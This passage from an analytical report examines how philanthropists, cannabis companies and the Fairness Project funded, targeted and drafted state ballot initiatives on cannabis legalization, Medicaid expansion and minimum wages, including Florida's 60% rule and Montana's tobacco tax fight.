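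Meanwhile, local activists formed a coalition called ReformCA to write the 2016 measure. At a meeting in Oakland in January 2015, Zimmerman urged them to let DPA lead a single campaign. Panzer objected that only Soros had the money in 1996, and warned that this time there would be "other people with money." He thought the activists could use another donor to bargain with DPA.

The new donor was Sean Parker, the billionaire co-founder of the music-sharing service Napster, who had supported DPA since he met Nadelmann in 2007. Parker backed his own draft, which became Proposition 64. About 20 California groups had written proposals, and most gave way as the size of his likely contribution became clear. ReformCA was also having trouble raising money for a signature drive, according to Cannabis Now's *CA Legalization Initiatives Unite for 2016*.

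MJBizDaily's *ReformCA Likely to Throw in Towel, Won't Gather Signatures for Legalization Initiative* (2015) describes the end of ReformCA's campaign that December. Six of the group's 14 board members had already defected to Parker. Its leader, Dale Sky Jones, said the rest were standing aside to avoid "mutually assured destruction," because most observers thought two legalization measures would split the vote and both lose. Parker's side had agreed to some changes, such as raising the possession limit for cannabis concentrate from four grams to eight. Jones still considered the draft flawed but said the amendments had removed the "poison pills."

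Supporters of California's Proposition 64 raised $22.8 million and opponents $1.6 million, according to the California Secretary of State (2017). Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 64, Marijuana Legalization (2016)* gives supporters $26.5 million, probably because it counts some transfers between committees twice. Parker gave $8.5 million, or 37% of the Secretary of State's total for supporters. A nonprofit reportedly backed by Soros gave $6.1 million. Lewis's son Daniel and Henry van Ameringen, a New York philanthropist, each gave about $1.25 million. Cannabis businesses were still minor donors. The committee sponsored by Weedmaps, a website for finding cannabis shops, reported $850,000.

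The opposition depended even more on one person. Julie Schauer, a retiree in Pennsylvania, gave nearly $1.4 million to Smart Approaches to Marijuana, the group behind most of the "no" campaign. She said in *The Quiet Money Race Behind California's Pot-Legalization Measure* (Huddleston, 2016) that she had meant the money for as many as five states. Proposition 64 passed with 57.1% of the vote.

### The dispute over donor control

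Gieringer, who had helped write Proposition 215, said Parker "sucked all the funding oxygen out of the air" and called the result "a hostile buyout by a billionaire." NORML still endorsed the measure, as did many of the activists whose drafts it had replaced.

Zimmerman had argued for central control at the Oakland meeting. By his rough estimate, a third of likely voters strongly favored legalization, a third strongly opposed it, and the rest leaned in favor without much enthusiasm. He said a campaign had to write its measure for this last group, and that activists were likely to demand too much. He also feared that opponents would use competing initiatives to argue that even supporters couldn't agree on how to legalize cannabis safely. He had once seen support for a California health care initiative fall from 70% to 27% after insurance companies advertised against it.

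Debby Goldsberry, a longtime activist, answered that she cared most about the third who already supported legalization, because the details would decide whether people like her could earn a living. Small growers had the same worry. When their state association polled its 750 members on Proposition 64, 31% supported it, 31% opposed it and 38% were undecided. The measure gave them some protection by barring licenses for large-scale cannabis businesses for five years.

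The vote can't settle this argument. Zimmerman's side got a single measure and won easily, but it also had polls near 60% and 14 times as much money as its opponents. In *California Pot Initiative Backed by Gavin Newsom and Sean Parker Gains Support*, Sullum found ReformCA's draft similar to Parker's, so ReformCA's might have won with the same budget. But it might never have qualified for the ballot, because ReformCA couldn't pay for signatures. Gieringer blamed Parker for ReformCA's lack of money, but the local groups had not raised enough in 1996 either.

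Central control more clearly affected who could bargain over the measure's text. ReformCA won concessions because it could still threaten to put a second measure on the ballot, and a group that couldn't make that threat had much less influence. The Chronicle of Philanthropy concludes that concentrated donor power worked well for changing laws but left the movement less attentive to race, class and what would happen after legalization.

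### From philanthropists to cannabis companies

By 2016, earlier victories had created businesses that would profit from further legalization. The Center for Public Integrity examined donors of at least $5,000 to that year's five adult-use campaigns, using records available in August. In Nevada, at least 39 of the 47 donors had a financial interest in legal cannabis, and they gave $625,000 of the roughly $1 million raised. They included more than a dozen medical dispensaries and five beer distributors, which would get the first chance at licenses to sell and distribute cannabis to adults. In Colorado four years earlier, only two of 17 major donors had ties to the industry, and they gave $42,000 out of $3.3 million.

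In October the Associated Press found that national advocacy groups were still paying for most of the campaigns, according to Fortune's *Deep-Pocketed Donors Fighting the Pot-Legalization Movement* (2016). Two-thirds of the large donors across the five campaigns had a financial stake, but traditional advocates had given about $7 million of the $11.6 million. In Massachusetts, 11 of the 18 major donors came from the cannabis industry, but they had contributed only $80,000 of nearly $500,000. Industry funding was further along in Nevada than in most states.

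Opponents of legalization also received business money. Insys Therapeutics, which was developing a synthetic version of a compound in cannabis, gave at least $500,000 to oppose legalization in Arizona, the only one of the five states where the measure lost. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson spent $2 million against Nevada's measure and $1 million against the one in Massachusetts.

Companies soon became the main funders. When Ohio voters legalized adult-use cannabis in 2023, most of the campaign's money came from growers, processors and dispensary owners. MPP gave $175,000. The following September, MJBizDaily's *Longtime marijuana advocacy groups absent from 2024 ballot in FL, ND* (2024) reported that DPA, MPP and New Approach were all missing from the campaigns in Florida and North Dakota. Trulieve, Florida's largest medical cannabis company, had by then provided $75.3 million of the Florida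 campaign's $82.8 million.

Brian Vicente, the chair of MPP's board, said no philanthropist or nonprofit could have paid for a campaign the size of Florida's. MPP offered its expertise instead, but the Florida campaign had not replied. North Dakota's campaign was much smaller, at $226,500, but it too was funded almost entirely by licensed medical cannabis businesses. In 2022, New Approach's advocacy fund had supplied more than half the budget for a similar measure there. All three measures lost, Florida's because it fell short of the 60% of the vote the state requires.

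### What industry money changed

Florida's measure shows most clearly how a company's interests could match the text of a law. It would have let existing medical operators sell to all adults, and Trulieve already had more than 200 shops in various states. It didn't legalize growing at home or set up a program for people harmed by past enforcement, and it left the legislature to decide whether to license new companies. Proposition 64, funded mostly by philanthropists, let adults grow six plants at home and set aside money for communities hurt by drug enforcement, starting at $10 million a year and rising to $50 million.

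The source of the money doesn't explain all of these differences. The philanthropists behind Washington's 2012 initiative insisted on removing home growing because it polled badly, and a sponsor who needs 60% of the vote in Florida has even more reason to leave out unpopular provisions. But polling is a weaker explanation for a draft that favors companies that already hold licenses. A 2015 Ohio measure went further by reserving commercial growing for the investors who paid for the campaign, and voters rejected it. Nadelmann warned the next year against "creating mini-Ohios."

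Industry funding also let opponents compare legalization's backers to the tobacco industry. Philanthropists had been able to say that they wanted fewer arrests and had nothing to gain. Dan Riffle resigned as an MPP lobbyist because he thought the group had become too close to businesses that profit from greater use. Shaleen Title, a former Massachusetts cannabis regulator, predicted that people would stop supporting legalization as executives and shareholders took over from patients. Her prediction is hard to test. A slim majority of Americans told Gallup in 2024 that cannabis harms users and society, but they may have been reacting to its effects or to the shops rather than to corporate control.

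Some donors from cannabis companies said they had motives other than profit. Steve White, whose company owned dispensaries in Arizona and other states, gave more than $54,000 to Arizona's 2016 campaign and said he wanted to protect patients from unfair prosecution. Many of the philanthropists also had personal motives, including Lewis, who used cannabis himself.

### The groups since 2020

New Approach PAC's income fell sharply after 2020, its busiest year. It raised $10.7 million that year, $2.8 million in 2022 and $60,000 in 2024, and reported no contributions from January through November 2025, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *New Approach PAC*. The drop was partly because its donors became interested in psychedelic drugs. Ballotpedia records that New Approach gave $4.6 million to Colorado's 2022 psychedelics initiative and about $375,000 to that year's cannabis measures in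 North and South Dakota.

MPP also had money trouble. It spent more than it took in during 2022, later ended its lobbying in Washington, D.C., and held merger talks with NORML that failed in spring 2024. MJBizDaily attributed the legacy groups' fundraising problems partly to their repeated wins, which had made the cause feel less urgent to supporters.

In November 2026, no state voted on a new legalization initiative. The two statewide cannabis measures, in Massachusetts and Idaho, sought to restrict legalization or citizens' power to bring it about, and voters rejected both, as Law360's *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures* reported. The ballot program has run out of donors and of states where it could win easily, and advocates now look mainly to legislatures. NORML's *Election Results Raise Hopes for State Marijuana Policy Reforms* (2026) names Iowa, North Carolina,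 Pennsylvania, Texas and Wisconsin as the states to watch, and none of them allows citizens' initiatives.

### A donor network compared with a standing organization

The cannabis donors could act quickly because no board had to approve a grant and nobody had to raise money first. Zimmer made his pledge in February 1996, and by April 24 the campaign had submitted about 800,000 signatures. The Fairness Project also funds campaigns early, but it has to raise most of its budget anew for each election.

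A network also let donors back different plans. When Lewis disagreed with Nadelmann, he funded another organization, MPP, which went on to win in Colorado. In a single organization, the losing side usually has to accept the decision or leave. But donors in a network may finance competing measures in the same state, as nearly happened in California in 2015.

Advisers provided much of the network's continuity. Boyd worked on the lawsuit that followed Proposition 215, advised Lewis, and still ran New Approach three decades later. Lewis's program survived his death because Boyd and Daniel Lewis carried it on, and its biggest year came seven years later. The loss of donors' interest did more damage than his death did. The Fairness Project could move from wages to Medicaid and then to abortion rights as donors' priorities changed, but a group founded to legalize cannabis can't easily change causes.

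The cannabis network was somewhat more open about its donors than the Fairness Project. Newspapers could list Proposition 215's main donors before the vote because those donors gave in their own names, and New Approach PAC's tax category requires it to name its contributors. The Fairness Project doesn't have to name its donors, and neither did the nonprofit that reportedly carried Soros's money in 2016. Neither model gives local activists a vote on how donors use the money, although a coalition that invites the Fairness Project into its state can at least begin with its own proposal.

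When the donors left, little money remained for work after legalization. Small nonprofits are trying to direct some of the legal market's benefits to people harmed by prohibition, but few foundations apart from Soros's have supported them.

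## How the programs chose states

Ballot programs mostly chose states by elimination. The Fairness Project's leaders described most of their criteria in interviews, and the group's spending suggests the rest. A state had to allow initiatives, and its legislature had to be refusing something voters wanted. The proposal had to poll well, and people in the state had to be willing to work and pay for it. The group also considered the cost of qualifying for the ballot, the share of the vote required to pass and whether legislators could undo the result.

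### Where an initiative was possible and necessary

State law rules out many states because it does not allow citizens' initiatives. According to Health Management Associates, a consulting firm, 19 states had not expanded Medicaid when Maine voted in November 2017, and nine of them had no citizens' initiative: Alabama, Georgia, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin.

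That week Jonathan Schleifer, then the Fairness Project's executive director, explained why Maine's success would not spread everywhere. Axios' *Why there won't be a wave of Medicaid ballot initiatives* reports that the group "tries to focus on fights it can win" and that Schleifer thought Texas and Florida made such votes difficult, though expansion there would have covered millions of people. Florida required 60% support, and he said the Texas legislature had a lot of power to undo initiatives. Texas in fact has no statewide initiative process.

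The group has also said openly that it looks for legislatures that disagree with their voters. Kelly Hall, who later held Schleifer's job, said on a Daily Kos podcast in 2023 that when legislatures fail to represent people, "that's where the real opportunity for ballot measures arises." She had given a practical reason the year before in When the People Decide's *Ballot initiatives in 2022 and beyond*, saying that the legislature is the easier and cheaper route if advocates can win there. She applied this reasoning to abortion rights, counting ten states where citizens could amend the constitution and lawmakers had already imposed major restrictions.

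Nebraska fit this description well. Supporters introduced a Medicaid expansion bill every year from 2013. Molly McCleery of Nebraska Appleseed, a local advocacy group, recalls in *Medicaid Expansion Mobilizes States* that the bills received less attention and support each time.

Montana, where the group had its only Medicaid defeat, fit less well. The legislature there had expanded Medicaid in 2015, but only until June 2019. The 2018 initiative would have removed the expiry date and raised the tobacco tax, but it failed with 47% of the vote. Legislators then renewed the program with work requirements and higher premiums, although Axios had warned in 2017 that a legislature would be unlikely to pass a policy voters had rejected. They may have been willing to do so because they could read the result as a vote against the tax.

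Hall screened issues in a similar way. She said some policies are too complex for a single yes-or-no vote, and that the Affordable Care Act could never have passed as a ballot measure because it had too many interlocking parts. Medicaid expansion was much simpler because a state was deciding whether to join one existing part of that law.

### Polls, partners and money

The Fairness Project polls before it commits to a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported that Nebraska state senator Adam Morfeld emailed the group after reading about Maine's vote, and that it soon ran a statewide poll. The poll found that residents were very sympathetic to helping their neighbors get coverage.

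The group's leaders have talked about "enough" support without giving a figure, so outsiders have to infer the lead they want. Nearly 71% of Idahoans liked the general goal in the 2016 poll, and 61% of voters backed expansion two years later. In Utah, a poll cited by the Commonwealth Fund found that 62% wanted the question put to voters, and 53% then voted yes. Both poll questions were easier to agree with than the measures themselves, so these drops of about ten points overstate how many people changed their minds. They still suggest that a campaign starting with support in the mid-50s would be at serious risk of losing.

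Polling is part of a longer preparation. Hall said in 2023 that "incubation work" often starts two years before a vote, while local organizations decide whether to run a measure, how to word it and whether the time is right. Nebraska's campaign took only a year from Morfeld's email to victory, but McCleery said her side had tested its arguments during the failed legislative campaigns, so much of the preparation was already done.

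A campaign also needs people in the state who will start it. *Mainers voted to expand Medicaid last year. Could these states be next?* (Zahn, 2018) describes how Luke Mayville drove a motorhome around Idaho in the summer of 2017 to gauge support for expansion. By the following April, his group had about 40,000 of the 56,192 signatures it needed. Hall said the hospital association and other health groups took the idea seriously only after the organizers had made progress. The Fairness Project was therefore choosing partly among states where residents had already started organizing.

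Missouri's first attempt lacked that support. Gary Peterson led a long-shot effort to collect 100,000 signatures for the November 2018 ballot. He couldn't persuade the state Democratic Party to join, and only local church groups backed him. He suspended the campaign in February 2018.

Several larger organizations met in fall 2017 to consider the same idea and decided not to go ahead, according to Roncaglione, Marchant and colleagues, in *Yes! to Medicaid Expansion in Missouri*. The Fairness Project briefed them over the winter on how a campaign could succeed. In May 2018 the Health Forward Foundation, a health funder in the state, committed money and brought potential partners together. A poll that fall found that the measure was viable, and in November Missourians approved a higher minimum wage and medical cannabis, both by initiative. The partners formed a campaign committee in March 2019,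 and the state hospital association joined in June as a major donor.

Participants told Roncaglione and colleagues that in-state money was a prerequisite in Missouri, which was larger than the states that had already expanded Medicaid by initiative. An organization had to contribute $250,000, in cash or equivalent work, for a seat on the committee that controlled the budget. Most of the interviews took place after the vote, when participants could easily regard everything the winning side had as essential. But the campaign did stall without local money and move forward once a local funder committed, which supports their view.

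The Fairness Project did not apply this criterion in Utah, where it paid for nearly all of the campaign. Missouri's campaign cost more than twice as much as Utah's, and more than the group's total revenue in 2018. The group's spending suggests that it would pay for a campaign alone in a small state but needed local donors in a larger one. Schleifer came close to saying so in August 2020, when he told Healthcare Dive that he would love hospital chains and insurers to invest in the next states.

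### Costs, voting rules and legislatures

In late 2022, the manager of Florida's Medicaid expansion campaign, Jake Flaherty, estimated that qualifying for the ballot would cost at least $10 million and advertising another $10 million, according to KFF Health News' *Why Medicaid Expansion Ballots May Hit a Dead End*. The campaign had about $250,000 on hand. It needed nearly 900,000 signatures, and because the state had banned payment per signature, it would have to pay canvassers by the hour, at about $20.

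In August 2020, Healthcare Dive named Florida as the Fairness Project's next target. The group gave the Florida campaign more than $400,000 in legal services, printing and other help, but its last donation came that October. Hannah Ledford, then its campaigns director, said the group was "not set up to do multiyear, multi-decade in some cases, advocacy pushes." She said it would return once Florida had a strong and viable campaign. Florida's organizers wanted to spend years building local support first, and one of them acknowledged this was not the Fairness Project's model.

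Florida's legislature has since made qualifying harder. A 2025 law, HB 1205, shortened deadlines and imposed new rules on petition drives, and some counties raised their signature-checking fees by more than 3,000%, according to WPTV's *Florida's Medicaid expansion effort delayed until 2028 as petition costs soar*. The campaign, which now needs about a million signatures, postponed its measure from 2026 to 2028. The American Heart Association and the political arm of the American Cancer Society joined the campaign in February 2026, according to ACS CAN's *Leading Patient Advocacy Organizations Join Effort to Bring Medicaid Expansion* (2026).

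Besides needing a majority of everyone voting in the election, a Wyoming campaign must collect signatures equal to 15% of the votes in the previous general election, and if it loses, it can't try again for five years. An initiative also can't force legislators to appropriate money, which Medicaid expansion requires. Wyoming's voters last enacted an initiative in 1992, and the state's Medicaid advocates decided to work through the legislature.

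Schleifer named the share of the vote required to pass a measure and the legislature's power to undo the result as reasons to avoid a state. The Fairness Project's choices fit the first reason better than the second. It backed a campaign in Utah, where the legislature can easily amend a law passed by ballot initiative. Schleifer said in Daily Kos' *Big progressive election day wins in very red states point the way* that the group spent another $400,000 after the vote to hold Utah's officials to the result.

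The later campaigns in Oklahoma, Missouri and South Dakota reduced this danger by using constitutional amendments. When legislators in those states wanted to loosen or end expansion in 2026, they had to ask voters again. Hall called this "a testament to the strength of the original strategy" in a comment the Fairness Project reprinted.

### From 19 states to seven

Ten of the 19 states without Medicaid expansion allowed initiatives in 2017. Seven had expanded by that route five years later:

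| State | Main obstacles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Governor opposed expansion | Passed in 2017 with 59% |
| Idaho | Signatures from 6% of registered voters, with minimums in over half of legislative districts | Passed in 2018 with 61% |
| Nebraska | About 85,000 signatures, with minimums in 38 counties | Passed in 2018 with 54% |
| Utah | 113,143 signatures, with minimums in 26 of 29 senate districts; legislature can amend the result | Passed in 2018 with 53% |
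| Oklahoma | Only 90 days to collect signatures | Passed in 2020 with 50.5% |
| Missouri | Little local support in early 2018 | First effort suspended; passed in 2020 with 53% |
| South Dakota | Amendment needs twice as many signatures as a statute | Passed in 2022 with 56% |
| Mississippi | Yes votes must equal at least 40% of all votes cast in the election | Planned for 2022; court ruling disabled the initiative process in 2021 |
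| Florida | 60% supermajority; high cost of qualifying | Never reached the ballot; now planned for 2028 |
| Wyoming | Majority of everyone voting; limits on spending measures | Advocates turned to the legislature |

The selection was less tidy than the table suggests, because the Fairness Project dropped some states as it learned more about them or as the rules changed. After the 2018 elections, it was considering all six remaining states, including Florida and Wyoming. As late as January 2021, Schleifer said the group was working on Mississippi, which it dropped only after a court decision that May.

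Only Idaho's measure would have met Florida's 60% requirement. Maine's came close, but the other five won with between 50.5% and 56% of the vote. These results gave the program good reason to doubt that a Florida measure would reach 60%, even though organizers there were confident that voters would approve expansion and a 2017 poll put support at 67%.

These criteria left out many of the people expansion was meant to help. About 78,000 Idahoans earned too much for Medicaid and too little for subsidized insurance, and Nebraska's measure promised coverage to about 90,000 people. By comparison, KFF, a health research organization, estimated that 2.2 million uninsured adults with no other coverage options lived in the states that still refused expansion in 2022. The Fairness Project could reply that the $20 million needed for one uncertain campaign in Florida would have paid for five in Utah.

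### The arithmetic of a supermajority

Suppose a measure polls at 62% and loses six points during the campaign. It finishes with 56%, which passes in a state that requires a simple majority but fails in Florida, which requires 60%. To pass in Florida after the same loss, it would have to start at 66% or higher. In general, support in the viability poll has to exceed the required share by at least the loss the campaign expects.

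The 60% rule also makes a measure easier to defeat. Of every 100 voters, 62 begin in favor. Under a simple majority, opponents have to change the minds of about 12 of them, nearly a fifth of the measure's supporters. Under the 60% rule, they have to change just over two, or about one supporter in 30. A typical statewide poll of 800 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it can't reliably show that a measure with 62% support is above 60%.

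Florida voters adopted the 60% requirement in 2006 with 57.8% of the vote. Since then, 13 measures have won a majority but fallen short of 60%, including five citizens' initiatives. One was a 2014 amendment to legalize medical cannabis, which got 57.6%. Supporters tried again two years later and won 71%, so a narrow failure doesn't always rule out a later win in the same state.

### Florida's 2024 cannabis amendment

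The campaign for adult-use cannabis in Florida appeared to have the 60% support it needed. University of North Florida polls found 67% support in November 2023 and 64% the following July. Florida Politics reported that the university's October 2024 poll was again close to the 2023 level, and that the university's pollster, Michael Binder, said the amendment was on track to pass. But Marijuana Moment had noted in the summer that some other surveys put support below 60%, and Binder had warned that heavy spending by opponents might lower support.

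Supporters of the measure, Amendment 3, eventually raised $152.27 million, nearly $144.6 million of it from Trulieve, according to Jacksonville Today's *Voters say no to recreational marijuana* (2024). That was easily enough to pay for signatures and advertising, the costs that had stopped Florida's Medicaid campaign.

Governor Ron DeSantis led the opposition. He campaigned against both Amendment 3 and an abortion rights amendment on the same ballot, and his chief of staff chaired two committees that raised more than $30 million to defeat them. DeSantis used Trulieve's spending as an argument against Amendment 3. He said the amendment would cement the company's "monopoly" and that Trulieve could justify spending so much only because it would "guarantee them a massive profit stream."

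Amendment 3 received 55.9% of the vote on November 5, 2024. It had nearly 1.3 million more votes in favor than against but fell about 436,000 short of the 60% it needed to pass. The abortion amendment also won a majority but failed.

The result was about ten points below the university's October poll, and the reason isn't clear. The opposition campaign may have persuaded people late. But the same university found 66% support for legalization in February 2025 (News4Jax, 2025), so any voters it persuaded would have had to change back within three months. Some respondents may have liked legalization in general but disliked this amendment, or the company paying for it. Either way, polling six or seven points above the requirement did not make it safe to launch the campaign.

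Trulieve's side tried again for 2026 and had collected 613,206 valid signatures by the summer of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida Marijuana Legalization Initiative (2026)*. The amendment did not reach the ballot.

### Florida's 2020 minimum wage amendment

Four years earlier, Florida voters had approved a $15 minimum wage with 60.8% of the vote, about 86,000 votes more than it needed. The amendment raised the rate in steps from $8.56 in 2020 to $15 in September 2026. Its supporters raised $6.27 million, less than a twentieth of what the cannabis campaign had, and spent $4 million of it on gathering signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida Amendment 2, $15 Minimum Wage Initiative (2020)*.

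The wage amendment looked like the weaker prospect. Its support averaged 61.5% across six polls and was 57% in the last one. The University of North Florida found 60% support that October, almost exactly the final result, so the university's polls don't always overstate support for ballot measures. A program that relied only on the university's polls would have chosen the cannabis amendment, which lost.

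Opposition probably explains much of the difference. The restaurant industry led the campaign against the higher wage, but the only opposing committee that Ballotpedia identified raised just $698,166. State measures to raise the minimum wage also pass unusually often. Voters approved 24 of 26 between 1996 and 2018, including one in Florida in 2004 that won 71%. But the approved measures averaged 60% of the vote, so a typical one would have been close to Florida's threshold.

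The Fairness Project had little to do with this win and was not among the four donors who supplied nearly 99% of the money. The largest donor was John Morgan's law firm, which gave $4.2 million. Morgan, a lawyer who chaired the campaign, lived in Florida, so he had less reason than a national group to look for an easier state.

### How the cannabis donors chose

The cannabis donors explained their choices less often, so their criteria must mostly be inferred from where they spent money. From 2012 through 2016, philanthropists and their allies backed adult-use initiatives in Alaska, Arizona, California, Colorado, Maine, Massachusetts, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. Seven of those nine states are in the West, and all nine already allowed medical cannabis. Ohio had no medical cannabis law when the investors' measure lost there in 2015.

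An existing medical cannabis law had practical advantages, because voters had seen a legal system operate and licensed businesses could help pay for the next campaign. The donors had also funded the campaigns for many of these medical laws, so returning to the same states let them reuse allies and experience. But the pattern partly reflects where initiatives are possible, because Western states are much more likely to allow them.

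They also wanted younger electorates, because young adults were more likely to support legalization. The main evidence for this preference is that they advised Richard Lee to wait for a presidential election, when more young people vote. They could get a younger electorate by choosing the year as well as the state.

State legislatures mattered less to cannabis donors' choice of states than they did for Medicaid. No legislature legalized adult-use cannabis until Vermont's did in 2018, so donors could start in almost any state that allowed initiatives, and they chose the ones with the friendliest voters. By 2017, most liberal states had expanded Medicaid through their legislatures, so the Fairness Project had to work in conservative states because few others were left.

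Trulieve, by contrast, chose Florida in 2024 because it had 156 shops there and sold more than a third of the state's medical cannabis products. An easier win in a state where it had no shops would have been worth far less to the company.

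## How the measures were written to survive polling and attack

By 2012, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the cannabis donors had settled on polling voters to find which policies a majority would accept, then drafting a law around those policies and limiting the campaign to a few matching arguments. For Proposition 215, activists had written the law they wanted and professionals had defended it afterward.

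The defeat of California's Proposition 19 in 2010 showed the need for more careful drafting. The measure left regulation and taxes to local governments, and opponents attacked the patchwork of rules it would have created. In a poll after the election, 50% of voters said cannabis should be legal, but only 46.5% had voted for the measure. *Selling cannabis regulation* (Crick, Cooke and Bewley-Taylor, 2014) attributes some of the difference to people who wanted legalization but disliked the measure's details.

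### Initiative 502

Alison Holcomb, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, drafted the state's Initiative 502 and directed its campaign. Her research found that about a third of voters supported legalization, a third strongly opposed it and a third were undecided. She told Day (2017), in *The 'pot momma' who convinced Washington state to legalise weed*, that she wrote the law for the undecided third, who thought prohibition was failing but were nervous about what would replace it.

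Polling in May 2011, before she filed the text, found 52% in favor of reform and 41% against. But 48% of voters had negative feelings about cannabis itself and only 24% had positive ones. To win, the campaign needed people who disliked the drug, so Holcomb offered them strict control on the model of liquor. Most of the main provisions, as the Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 502* (2012) describes them, answered a specific worry:

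| Voters' concern | Provisions in Initiative 502 |
|---|---|
| Use by teenagers | Minimum age of 21; no licensed premises within 1,000 feet of a school, playground, park or library; limits on advertising |
| Impaired driving | Automatic guilt at 5 nanograms of THC, the main active chemical, per milliliter of blood; for drivers under 21, an offense at any level above zero |
| Who could sell it, and how much | State licenses; shops that sell nothing but cannabis and related equipment; a limit of one ounce per purchase; no growers with a stake in shops |
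| Where the money would go | A 25% tax at each of three stages of sale, with most of the revenue reserved for health care, drug prevention and research |

The law also contained the campaign's arguments. The enacted text of the Washington State Legislature's *Initiative 502* (2012) opens with three purposes: letting police concentrate on violent and property crimes, raising tax revenue, and taking cannabis away from illegal organizations. The Los Angeles Times' *Unlikely allies behind marijuana votes in Washington, Colorado* (2012) reported that the campaign repeatedly stressed three messages, which were almost the same as these purposes.

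The driving limit was the most disputed of these provisions. Blood THC doesn't track impairment as closely as blood alcohol does, and patients who used cannabis daily feared they would exceed the limit while sober. But in a poll reported by The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, 62% of voters said the limit made them more likely to support the initiative, and 11% said less likely. Many of the 62% were presumably among the 54% who already supported the measure, so the limit won over fewer voters than that figure suggests.

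Home growing polled badly, and the donors agreed to fund the campaign only after the drafters removed it from the measure. Adults would have to buy from licensed shops, but patients kept the right to grow their own, which they had won in 1998.

Initiative 502 passed with 55.7% of the vote, and Colorado's Amendment 64 won 55.3% on the same day, although it allowed home growing and had no automatic driving limit. Washington's two big concessions therefore look less necessary than they seemed from the polls. But they may have reduced the opposition, which raised only $16,000 in Washington, much of it from people in the medical cannabis business, compared with about $440,000 in Colorado. Crick and colleagues suggest that the driving limit and the money for drug prevention helped keep police and health groups quiet, though one of the three worked for the ACLU of Washington.

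Oregon's Measure 80, also on the ballot that day, was the kind of draft the donors wanted to avoid. It left out details on taxes, zoning and advertising, and it cited the Book of Genesis and George Washington's hemp crop. It lost with 46.6% of the vote. But its committee raised less than $50,000 in cash, compared with more than $6 million for Washington's campaign, so the loss can't be blamed on the wording alone. Weak polls had discouraged donors, and without donors the sponsors had no polling to guide the text.

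### What to fix in the text and what to leave open

A drafter also has to decide how much to leave to regulators. Initiative 502 set the terms voters asked about, which were the taxes, the age limit and the distance from schools. It gave the state's Liquor Control Board until December 1, 2013, to decide the rest, including the number of shops in each county, the labels and the rules for testing laboratories. By August 2015, 159 retail, 519 producer and 433 processor licenses were in effect, according to the Marijuana Policy Project's *Washington's I-502*.

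Leaving details to a regulator makes a law shorter and easier to correct, but voters have to trust that regulator. Washington used an existing agency known for controlling liquor. Oregon's Measure 80 would have created a seven-member commission, with five seats for growers and processors, to promote cannabis as well as regulate it.

Where state law allows both, drafters also choose between a statute and a constitutional amendment. Washington's drafters had to write a statute, but Colorado's could choose and wrote an amendment. The Denver Post, which had long favored legalization, opposed the measure partly because it thought the measure didn't belong in the state constitution.

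Medicaid campaigners had a strong reason to switch from statutes to constitutional amendments. By the time Oklahoma's campaign began in 2019, a governor or legislature had tried to limit expansion in all four states where voters had approved it, according to the Oklahoma Policy Institute's *SQ 802 information and resources*. Oklahoma's sponsors needed about 178,000 valid signatures for an amendment, nearly twice the number for a statute, and turned in about 313,000. Mistakes in an amendment are also harder to fix, since even a small correction needs another statewide vote.

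Wage measures have a simpler structure. Florida's 2020 amendment raised the minimum wage by 75% in steps of no more than 17%, which weakened the argument that a sudden jump would close businesses. After 2026 the rate rises with inflation. Otherwise, rising prices would gradually undo the increase, and supporters would have to pay for another campaign.

### Montana's tobacco tax

Pre-campaign polls measure opinion before anyone has spent money to change it. The hospitals and health groups that sponsored Montana's Initiative 185 learned this in 2018. They proposed to make the state's expiring Medicaid expansion permanent and to cover part of the state's share of the cost with a higher tobacco tax.

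Montana's I-185 would have raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by $2, to $3.70, and taxed e-cigarettes for the first time. It would have provided up to $26 million a year for Medicaid expansion and up to $10 million for veterans' services, help with quitting smoking, and home care, according to Ballotpedia's *Montana I-185, Extend Medicaid Expansion and Increase Tobacco Taxes Initiative (2018)*.

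The sponsors chose the tax partly because of polling. Jessica Rhoades, the governor's health policy adviser, said early surveys suggested it would improve the measure's chances, according to Stateline's *Lone Medicaid Expansion Defeat Offers Lessons for Other States* (2018). They also wanted to discourage smoking, and they knew the industry would fight. "We poked the bear, that's for sure," their spokeswoman, Amanda Cahill, said in KFF Health News' *Tobacco Tax Battle Could Torch Montana Medicaid Expansion* (2018).

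Altria, whose companies make Marlboro cigarettes, put $17.2 million into the campaign against the measure. Volz reported in *Record $26M Spent on Defeated Tobacco Tax Measure in Montana* that this was 98% of the opposing committee's money. Supporters raised $9.8 million, most of it from the state hospital association. Altria's advertisements said the tobacco tax would not cover the cost of the expansion and that all Montanans would end up paying, which supporters called false.

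The ballot wording helped the opponents. It began with four sentences about tobacco taxes and mentioned Medicaid only in the fifth. Ballotpedia reports that the sponsors wrote this language and state officials reviewed it. Jesse Cross-Call of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, said that a voter unfamiliar with the measure would have thought it was about raising taxes.

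A poll completed in early October showed the two sides tied at about 41%. Montana's initiative then lost with 47.3% of the vote, while voters in Idaho, Nebraska and Utah approved expansion. Adam Searing, a health policy researcher at Georgetown University, told Stateline that Montana's measure differed from the others only because it included a specific tax. That overstates the tax's role, because Montana was deciding whether to keep a program it already had, and Utah's measure also included a tax.

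Utah's Proposition 3 raised the state sales tax by 0.15 percentage points, or 15 cents on a $100 purchase, and passed with 53%. Every shopper in the state paid a little, so no company had much reason to spend millions against it. Montana's tobacco tax fell on a single industry that had the money and a strong reason to fight it. One state of each kind is weak evidence, but Altria's behavior elsewhere fits the pattern. The company also spent at least $6.2 million to defeat a tobacco tax in South Dakota that year, and the tobacco industry stayed out of the other three Medicaid campaigns.

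Drafters can avoid the problem by naming no source of funds. *Medicaid Expansion Across the Country* (Coleman, Nuzum and Hayes, 2019) reports that they did this in Idaho, Nebraska and Maine, where legislators had to find the money. Leaving out the funding invites a different attack. In Oklahoma, the governor's spokeswoman called the 2020 measure an "unfunded mandate" that would force deep cuts at state agencies, according to Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma Medicaid Expansion Initiative (2020)*. The measure passed by one percentage point, but no industry spent against it on Altria's scale.

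### Ohio's reserved growing sites

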